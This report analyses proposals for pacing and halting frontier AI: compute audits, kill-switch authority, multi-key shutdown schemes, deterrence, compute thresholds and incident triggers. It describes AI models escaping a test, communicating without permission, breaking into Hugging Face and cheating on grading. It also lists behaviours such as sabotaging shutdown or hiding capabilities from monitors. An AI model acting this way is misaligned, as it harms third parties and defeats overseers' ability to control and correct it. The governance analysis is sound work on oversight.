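The estimates come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the basic point, that a company loses little time if it is only briefly without its newest tool, doesn't depend on the model's details.

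These delays are all much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, because the gain per day falls as the wait grows. Amodei's outline would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, so the law could eventually produce a delay that long. But a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly" greater than the last. Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, which the wording does not guarantee.

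Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the start of its next big training run from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticises the plan, comparing it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

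Anthropic is also pausing general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. That may well be prudent, but the company could use a model for its own research before releasing it to the public. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, the public would usually get the model first.

Lifland also objects that Amodei relies too heavily on domestic measures. The AI Futures Project now wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

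### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks that developers should slow down on their own if they are worried. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability to discipline the industry, without a system of government approvals. Sacks also told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). After Amodei published the November outline, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing a leading company of asking for rules that would protect it from competition, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

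Amodei's essay had already addressed the argument about liability. Amodei says that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules, but that liability alone will not ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for a federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

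The waiting period would also be a poor way to keep competitors out, because it delays whoever has the strongest model and gives others a chance to catch up. Testing and licensing could more plausibly be used that way, since large companies could influence which tests the government adopts and which auditors it approves. Alaga and Schuett worried in 2023 that developers would lobby for weaker requirements. Westover also fears regulatory capture, but because it could let dangerous work continue with approval, rather than because it could exclude competitors.

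Sacks's alternative does not solve the original problem. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law.

### Who would check how companies use their compute

Every version of pacing requires somebody to look inside the companies, though the plans differ in what that person would look for.

| Plan | What somebody must measure | Who would measure it |
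|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated pausing* | Dangerous capabilities; whether similar work has stopped | Developers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The request does not specify | The request does not specify |
| AI Futures, pause | Whether all compute is serving outside customers | Auditors, with help from whistleblowers |
| AI Futures, compute minimums | How much compute goes to each use; how capable internal models are | Third-party or government auditors |
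| AI Futures, older models only | The age of each model used for AI research | Auditors who can see what the models are doing |
| AI Futures, risk limit | The monthly risk of an AI takeover at each company | Several third-party assessors |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | How both countries use their compute, including hidden chips | Embedded auditors, with hardware checks |
| Amodei's outline | The risks of each model; whether it is significantly more capable; how staff use it during the wait | The company, government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |

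In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly all of these plans need the same first step. Companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors would verify the reports. Even a waiting period needs this, because a company could otherwise use its new model for research on unmonitored computers. Small omissions could matter, since a company allowed to use 15% of its compute for research would exceed that limit by a third if it hid another 5%.

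The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, may supply some of the auditors. Amodei says it recommends industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these measures commits a company to pause training or shut down a model. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, who could face the "soft pressure" that Saurous described in California.

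## Who would hold the power to halt, and who could check it?

An outside auditor might discover that a company is using too much compute for research, but somebody with more authority would have to make it stop. The US Commerce Department used that kind of authority against Anthropic on June 12, 2026. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

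The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably sent an "is informed" letter, which lets export officials impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

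The officials may have been right about the danger, but they had no published standard to meet, and no independent body weighed the evidence before the models went offline. Transformer's commentary *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asked who gets to halt models in this way, and on what evidence.

### Control under each plan

Most plans for a halt or shutdown divide the work among several organisations. In the table below, "implied" means that whoever has a duty would presumably also bear its cost.

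| Plan | Who builds the capacity | Who pays | Who operates it | Who decides to use it | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated pausing*, with a mutual auditor | Developers and the auditor | Developers (implied) | Developers | The auditor, when a model fails a test | The auditor |
| National model registry | A national agency | Mostly buyers, sellers and banks, who do the checking | Buyers, sellers and banks | The agency | The agency |
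| AI Kill Switch Act | AI companies | AI companies (implied) | AI companies | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary or a federal appeals court |
| CNAS's licensed chips | Chipmakers | Chipmakers, with easier exports in return | The chipmaker or a regulator | A government | The government, by renewing licences |
| Court order to a data centre | The data centre's operator | Unsettled | The operator | A judge | The judge or a higher court |
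| *Keep the Future Human* | Chipmakers | Chipmakers (implied) | By default, the company that sold the chips | Governments, and later an international agency | The governments that set the caps |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The countries that sign | Governments, at least for early trials | National authorities and an international technical body | An Executive Council; its technical body's director-general in an emergency | The Executive Council |
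| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Rival states | Each state (implied) | Spies, hackers and armed forces | Each state's leaders, alone | Nobody, once the damage is done |

Whoever decides on a halt usually needs someone else to carry it out. This is a modest safeguard, since an engineer or a bank can question an order that looks absurd. Less often, an independent body can reverse the decision. The Kill Switch Act and a court order both allow an appeal to a different body. MIRI's draft has a weaker check, under which the director-general's emergency changes lapse unless the Council approves them.

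### Companies with a switch of their own

Developers can act fastest because they usually run the models, but they have reasons not to shut them down. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", because a shutdown costs a company money and helps its competitors. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks a switch will fail unless the company has decided in advance what it will do when something goes wrong.

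In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, Hadfield uses OpenAI to show how weak a company's internal checks can be. Its nonprofit board had looked like an off switch because it could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Hadfield recalls the journalist Ezra Klein's conclusion that such a board has little real power against billions of dollars.

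Cloud companies also have a stake in the outcome. Sacks's "trusted partner" was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its compute. An investor would normally want the model to stay online, so a warning from one may deserve extra weight. But a cloud company that also sells its own models could gain from a rival's shutdown, so officials would need to check its evidence independently.

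Chipmakers could share control with a regulator. The technology news site Slashdot describes an academic proposal in which the regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence and the chipmaker would administer it, so neither could easily run the system alone. But this arrangement would reassure foreign customers much less if both answered to the US government.

### One official, one agency or a judge

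The AI Kill Switch Act relies on a single official, who can decide quickly. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, consider the company's objection and set any fine for disobedience. The only decision-maker outside the executive branch would be the appeals court, which would rule after the system was off.

Congress would receive a report on the incident, but the Act sets no deadline for it and gives Congress no special power to cancel the order. The Act also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws. That protects trade secrets and details that could help hackers, but it would leave journalists and customers with little information to investigate with if they suspected an order was political.

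An order under the Act has no expiry date either. If the company lost its appeal, the system could stay off until the Secretary chose to lift the order. Congress could copy the thirty-day limit that MIRI's draft places on emergency changes, and require a judge's approval for any longer order. The Secretary could still act within minutes.

Hadfield's registry would also give the decision to one agency, but the thousands of companies that buy models' services would carry it out. Each would have to make sure that a model was registered, just as banks already have to check their customers and employers have to check that workers have permission to work. The government would not need to police each sale, because the buyers' own lawyers would refuse to break the law.

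Developers would confidentially disclose their training data, computing methods, known capabilities, safeguards and test results so that the agency could make informed decisions. Cancelling a registration could harm a hospital that depended on the model, and Hadfield's talk focuses on how to remove a model rather than how its users could object. The registry would do little about a model that a developer used only for its own research.

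Colgan and colleagues see a court order as the realistic route when companies refuse to act. A judge would be more independent than an agency or a minister, but getting an order takes time. Letting an official act first and a judge decide soon afterwards seems the best compromise for a single dangerous system. It is less suitable for halting all frontier AI, because no national court has authority over every country's data centres.

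### Votes among states

MIRI's draft agreement gives the United States and China each a veto on its Executive Council, so either country could block changes to existing rules. Once a ban on large training runs was in force, neither country could lift it alone, even if its companies were confident that their next model would be safe. That is useful if the greatest danger is that one government loses patience. But a veto could also prevent the Council from tightening a limit that better training methods had made obsolete.

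A majority vote would avoid some of these deadlocks, but neither great power is likely to accept being outvoted on its own national security. The draft could, for instance, require both countries to agree before relaxing a limit but let either one impose a temporary stop. This would make false alarms more common and expensive, so the stop would need to be short.

### Three keys out of five

Petrie suggests that several parties sign each chip licence, which would build a vote into the hardware. A shutdown command could work similarly. For example, five organisations could each hold a signing key, and a data centre's equipment would shut down only when it received an order with at least three valid signatures.

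Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 10% chance of signing an unjustified order and a 20% chance of refusing or being unreachable in a real emergency, and that the holders act independently. There are ten ways for exactly three of the five to sign an unjustified order, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%. Adding the cases where four or five sign, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%.

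| Signatures needed | Chance that an unjustified order succeeds | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder's | 10% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring three of five keys makes both misuse and failure in an emergency less likely than relying on a single key. Requiring all five would almost eliminate misuse, but the switch would fail in two out of three emergencies. Requiring two of five might be better for a brief, easily reversible stop, where a mistake would do less harm than a delay.

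The benefit depends on the holders being independent. If three of the five were agencies that obeyed the same president, that president could order a shutdown alone or block one. If the president was no more reliable than the other holders, the risks would return to 10% and 20%, as with a single key.

Under expiring licences, chips would need signatures to keep running, so a deadlock among the signatories would stop them. If a licence needed four signatures out of five, two absent signatories could halt every chip, whereas if a shutdown order needed four, the same two absences would keep the chips running. Before choosing how many signatures to require, governments would therefore have to decide whether they fear an unwanted halt or a failed shutdown more. People who expect AI to cause extinction would probably prefer a system that stops by default, while a hospital that relies on the chips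 would have good reason to prefer one that keeps running.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested to Hall a very strict version in which a chip stops unless it receives a message from "the authorities" every minute. No committee could vote 1,440 times a day, so computers would have to sign the messages automatically, and the holders would decide only when to turn their own computers off. Attackers who took over those computers could keep a forbidden project running without any official noticing at first.

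An article in CyberScoop objects more broadly that a mandatory kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will eventually exploit. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip of the 1990s, which encrypted phone calls but gave American officials a way to listen in. The chip used a kind of shared-key system, in which two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, although both belonged to the same government.

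The comparison fits remotely licensed chips better than the AI Kill Switch Act. The Act would leave the switch with the company, which can already turn off its own servers, and would not give the government a key that hackers could steal. An attacker could still use a badly protected switch to cause an outage, so companies would have to secure it as carefully as their model weights.

### A switch that rivals hold

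*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a way to stop an AI project without the owner's cooperation, a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. This is the best-known part of the strategy, which also covers keeping AI away from terrorists and strengthening a country's own industry. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*).

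Suppose one country begins a project to build superintelligence before anyone else. A rival learns about it through espionage and fears that the project will either give its owner overwhelming power or escape control. The rival could have an insider tamper with the training, hack the data centre's power or cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb the building. A country that expects this may decide not to start, and it can make the same threat in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to nuclear deterrence and think the great powers are already in something like this position.

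Deterrence has some advantages over MIRI's Council. It needs no treaty, and the country under suspicion cannot veto the response. Barnett and Scher list its limited need for cooperation as an advantage, though they prefer an agreed halt.

They point out that deterrence under MAIM depends on rivals being able to see and sabotage one another's projects. This is probably easy enough while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. Such projects also employ many people, some of whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit. But the number of chips needed may fall. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, close to the size of cluster that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies might miss.

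Barnett and Scher also worry about escalation. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures could prevent some misunderstandings, but they would do less to restrain a government that knew who had destroyed its most valuable data centre and wanted revenge.

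Deterrence also works best against a country that is pulling ahead. Two rivals moving at the same speed might each feel secure enough to leave the other alone, even if both projects were likely to escape human control. Leaders who believed in that danger would have a reason to sabotage any such project, but if leaders on both sides believed in it, they would also have a strong reason to negotiate a halt.

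MAIM could discourage a reckless project and perhaps gain time for negotiations, but it would not be a substitute for an agreed off switch. Each government would judge the evidence in secret, the target could not appeal, and the two sides would have no agreed way to resume development. Barnett and Scher suggest studying how countries could move from mutual threats to a verified agreement, perhaps through credible promises not to attack or a plan to share AI's benefits.

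### The Lawfare critique

In October 2026 Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier wrote in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, that basic features of lawmakers' kill switches "remain dangerously unclear", namely who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They cited a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. Such public demand makes these details more important, because officials may have to use whatever powers they have in a hurry.

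The complaint about who decides is the easiest to answer. The AI Kill Switch Act names a cabinet secretary, and MIRI's draft names a council. California's recommendations are less specific. Lost Coast Outpost reports that they would let state officials shut down systems "they deem dangerous". But a law can name the right person and still lack an effective check on them.

The Act does not define "shut down", so it is much less clear what would be shut off. MIRI's compute limits are far more exact, so a company could check whether a planned training run was legal without guessing how an official would judge it.

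The drafts also differ on what justifies a halt. The Act requires an actual incident, which protects companies from halts based on vague fears but may delay action until somebody has been hurt. Under MIRI's draft, exceeding a compute limit is enough. Inspectors would not have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, but the rule would inevitably stop some harmless ones.

The Act excludes anything that happens during structured testing from its list of incidents, so the flaw that a tester found in Fable's safeguards would probably not have justified the June shutdown, and the Secretary would have had to wait for a real incident. But the Act would leave export law as it is, so the Commerce Department could send the same letter again without meeting any of the Act's conditions.

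If the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Amodei had proposed a similar framework days before the letter arrived, which included protection against political favouritism.

That protection matters because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Congress could require officials to publish as much of their reasoning as security allowed and to explain why similar models could stay online. It would also have to stop officials from using export law or another older power to bypass the new process.

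## What would trigger a halt?

When the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, nobody had published a rule on how dangerous a model must be before the government can stop it. Such a rule needs a trigger, meaning the event, measurement or decision that starts a halt, pause or shutdown. Acting early will sometimes stop harmless work, but waiting may allow the damage to happen first.

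### Five ways to start

Some plans would restrict AI as soon as governments adopted them. *A Narrow Path*, for instance, would ban superintelligence. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have governments agree on a compute limit and block any training run above it. Other plans would take effect only after a model fails a test or does something harmful. Under MIRI's proposal, political leaders would decide whether to trigger a halt, and they could build the off switch now even if they haven't agreed on when to use it.

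The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in late 2024. The treaty is the clearest example of a proposal for countries to agree on a trigger in advance.

| What starts the restrictions | Examples | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the plan | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human*; MIRI's draft agreement | Governments agree to a ban |
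| Compute above a threshold | The Pause Button; ControlAI's training licences | Somebody plans a large enough training run |
| A failed capability test | *Coordinated pausing*; the Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Testers find a dangerous ability |
| An incident | AI Kill Switch Act | A model does something on the law's list |
| A later political decision | MIRI's off switch; the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Leaders conclude that the danger is great enough |

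The types overlap. MIRI's draft agreement would start with a ban, but it defines the banned training by compute. Amodei's outline uses capability as the trigger both for blocking dangerous models and for starting a waiting period.

Every plan needs politicians to act at some point. Agreement should be easier if they act early, because nobody knows yet which company or country will have to stop. In an emergency, they would know more about the danger, but it would be obvious who had to stop, and those companies or countries would object.

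### The conditional treaty

Under the 2024 proposal, countries including at least the United States and China would promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when AI had reached that point. The Existential Risk Observatory considered all existing AI far below that level, so signing then would not have stopped anyone's work.

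This is an international version of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a particular precaution if a particular danger appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that people can adopt one without agreeing whether major risks are imminent. A government that thinks loss of control is science fiction should expect the treaty to restrict it very little, but it might still refuse to sign if it thought the institutes were too easily alarmed.

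Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turn the idea into a procedure:

1. The institutes set a compute threshold and revise it over time.
2. A developer training a model above the threshold lets public testers examine it at intervals during development, including its inner workings.
3. Auditors, perhaps from accredited private firms, check the developer's security and risk management.
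4. If the institutes decide that the model poses an unacceptable risk, governments make sure that its development pauses.

Crossing the compute threshold starts an examination rather than a pause. The pause applies only to a model that fails, which makes it narrower than the pause in the 2024 article. Competitors could apparently continue until their own models failed.

The provisions also leave open what happens if the institutes can't tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The institutes should be convinced that it does not, but the duty to pause begins only when they determine that it does. Such uncertainty could be common, since testing is still an immature science, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score significantly, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

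Researchers disagree about where the burden of proof should lie. According to the same review, Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger, and suggests designing tests whose results would be hard to dispute, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil think that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. If the evidence about a model was unclear, its training would continue under Righetti's assumption and stop under Miotti and Wasil's requirement.

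Under the 2024 article's proposal, a company could keep developing general-purpose AI only if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002% a year. The article gives that figure, one chance in 50,000, as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. The AI Futures Project's illustrative limit for an AI takeover is 1% per company per month, or about 11% a year, which is more than 5,000 times as high.

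Reactor engineers can study known parts and past failures, but nobody has comparable data for a frontier model, so no company could demonstrate a risk as low as 0.002%. A regulator that applied the limit strictly would have to stop frontier development almost immediately, which would make the treaty's halt nearly unconditional.

Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, because those tests require access and security clearance. American officials might therefore have to declare an American model too dangerous without being sure that their Chinese counterparts would be as strict. The paper suggests that institutes recognise one another's results, but that requires a good deal of trust between rivals.

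### Why the Pause Button measures compute

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests as the trigger for a halt, because regulators can measure compute and step in before training has produced a dangerous model. Capability tests can also miss unforeseen dangers.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the same reason, although MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly if it could. It also calls its compute limit a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute training a superintelligence would take.

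The Pause Button paper gives two example figures from regulatory proposals, 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 40% of full speed, it would take a little under three days. Officials who first heard about the run when it crossed the limit would be too late to do much, so developers would have to declare large runs in advance.

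A cluster running at a tenth of the speed set by the cluster limit would need no special attention under that limit, yet it could reach the training limit of 10^25 FLOP in less than twelve days. To enforce the training limit, a regulator would have to watch clusters much smaller than those the cluster limit covers.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed limit will go out of date. They suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it, and that regulators have the power to act quickly on the panel's advice. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can update the compute threshold without going back to the full parliament.

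The panel would use broad capability tests to decide how far to lower the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer matches the scores of a 10^25 FLOP model using only 2×10^24. The panel could cut the limit to 2×10^24, then somewhat further to allow for errors in the tests. This is a sensible use for tests that are too unreliable to trigger a pause directly, because the panel only has to compare overall performance, not identify every danger. But the panel could respond only after the more efficient model already existed, and developers would have to disclose how much compute they had used.

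### How quickly a fixed threshold weakens

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and difficulty so they could compare models with no tests in common. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is at the fast end of the two- to sixfold range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

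The table shows how much of today's compute a run of 10^25 FLOP would be worth after better methods had accumulated.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2×10^25 | 4×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
| Threefold | 3×10^25 | 9×10^25 | 2.7×10^26 |
| Sixfold | 6×10^25 | 3.6×10^26 | 2.2×10^27 |

At the sixfold rate, a fixed threshold allows 36 times as much effective compute after two years. To keep it equally strict, governments would have to lower it from 10^25 to about 2.8×10^23 FLOP. The cluster that took 28 hours to reach the old limit would reach the new one in 46 minutes.

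According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil want countries to review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest every couple of months. At this speed, efficiency would improve sixfold between annual reviews but only by about 35% in two months, so frequent reviews look clearly better.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The 2023 executive order would not have required reports on the models below 10^26 FLOP.

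Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. It singles out *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would publish AI research on the assumption that inspectors could see every cluster capable of using it. A reply notes that the disclosure refers to "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute.

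Developers probably cannot match these models on a hidden cluster yet. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about 116 days, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a cluster of that size. But after two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, 1,000 H100s could do the equivalent in 32 days, and the researchers are unsure whether agencies would find a cluster that small.

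David Sacks objects to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a different reason. The threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later makes that comparison look doubtful, at least for Anthropic.

The concern about cost is more justified. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so more models exceed a fixed threshold each year, even as those below it become more capable. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Exempting companies with little revenue would protect most small developers, but the regulator would still have many models to examine.

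A low compute threshold is easier to defend if crossing it leads only to closer scrutiny, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends. The developer of a harmless model would then face some paperwork and testing rather than lose the whole project.

### A limit on prediction errors

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a trigger based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss falls as models improve. Companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

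Better training methods can lower the loss without extra compute, so a limit based on loss should stay relevant longer than a fixed FLOP limit. But Kaplan explains that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in response and is keen to work on shared measures, but thinks a complete scheme would have to make up for this and other drawbacks.

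### What the AI Kill Switch Act counts as an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act waits for a "covered incident". The U.S. House of Representatives text lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
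- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario" by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws) or "other structured testing".

Only the item on deaths and damage requires anybody to suffer harm. The loss-of-control item is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, since nobody intended that goal. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a minor case should not lead to a shutdown, but companies might have to report many of them.

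Anthropic has suggested a different standard in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained. The bill would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These thresholds are higher than the Act's, but because a threat would be enough, officials might block a model before it had misbehaved.

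### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how its models escaped a cybersecurity test. The models exchanged messages without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was also involved. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

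| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised messages and internet access |
| 4–8 July | The models' activity causes an internal outage; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its models to the break-in |
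| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

An immediate ban might have prevented the incident, depending on its terms. MIRI's training limit would almost certainly have stopped anyone from building a new model of this size, or any other frontier model. Aguirre's much higher cap probably would not have. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI that gets into outside networks fits the incident well, but OpenAI might not have known it was breaking such a rule until the models got out.

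McCandlish says that a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP did not by itself cover the incident, IT之家 reports. That implies that the main model used less compute, although McCandlish also says that Anthropic cannot see other companies' training data. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have been more likely to cover the incident.

Under the conditional treaty, crossing that limit would have led to tests, and OpenAI was already running tests when the models escaped. A treaty that makes governments test dangerous models more often would therefore need strict containment rules, or the tests it triggers could cause an incident.

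The test score would not have revealed the most important problem, which was that the models were attacking another company, Hugging Face. Many of them already had the right answers through cheating, but continued the attack because they wrongly expected stricter grading. OpenAI says that this did not improve their scores. Under the scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, a high hacking score could have started an industry-wide pause if OpenAI had treated it as a failed safety test. But only a record of the models' actions would have revealed the attack.

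An incident trigger could have worked earlier if somebody had understood the signs in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The managers who handled the July outage did not know how important those signs were. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and AI company employees published their letter on pacing the same month, but neither the bill nor the letter stopped any training.

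OpenAI has since adopted a faster trigger. When its monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, which settles the question that the conditional treaty leaves open. A short pause in one experiment is much less disruptive than a national halt, so the same rule would be harder to justify for a whole industry. OpenAI could also change the rule, since it is company policy.

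### Would the Act have applied?

The draft Act is dated 13 July, before either company had said anything in public, so the break-in did not prompt its wording. The break-in is still a good test of the text, and the result is discouraging.

| Condition in the Act | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Took over $100 million of computing power | Unclear | Unclear |
| The company offers it to others | No | Yes |
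| Brought in $500 million in the previous year | No | No, if the Act counts each model separately |
| Its behaviour is on the list of incidents | Probably, as loss of control | Probably, as loss of control |
| The incident happened outside structured testing | Disputable | Disputable |

If the research model took less than 10^26 FLOP, its computing power would have cost under $56 million on H100s rented at $2 an hour, or under $111 million if the chips ran at half speed. The answer therefore depends on how the Secretary calculates the cost. Counting failed experiments would raise the cost further.

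If the Act counts revenue separately for each model, no model could meet the revenue condition until the calendar year after its release. GPT-5.6, for example, came out in 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Congress could avoid this delay by counting all of a company's revenue from AI.

Even if the Act had applied, an order would have added little, because OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. OpenAI (2026) reports that the company later deactivated and encrypted the research model. The Act would have mattered more if OpenAI had refused to act.

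The exemption for testing is the hardest condition to judge. The Act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the models reached the internet. But the Act doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode took place during a structured test. Congress could fix this by exempting only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment. Testers could then provoke dangerous behaviour without reporting every case, but an escape would count as an incident.

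## Could the capacity be built in time?

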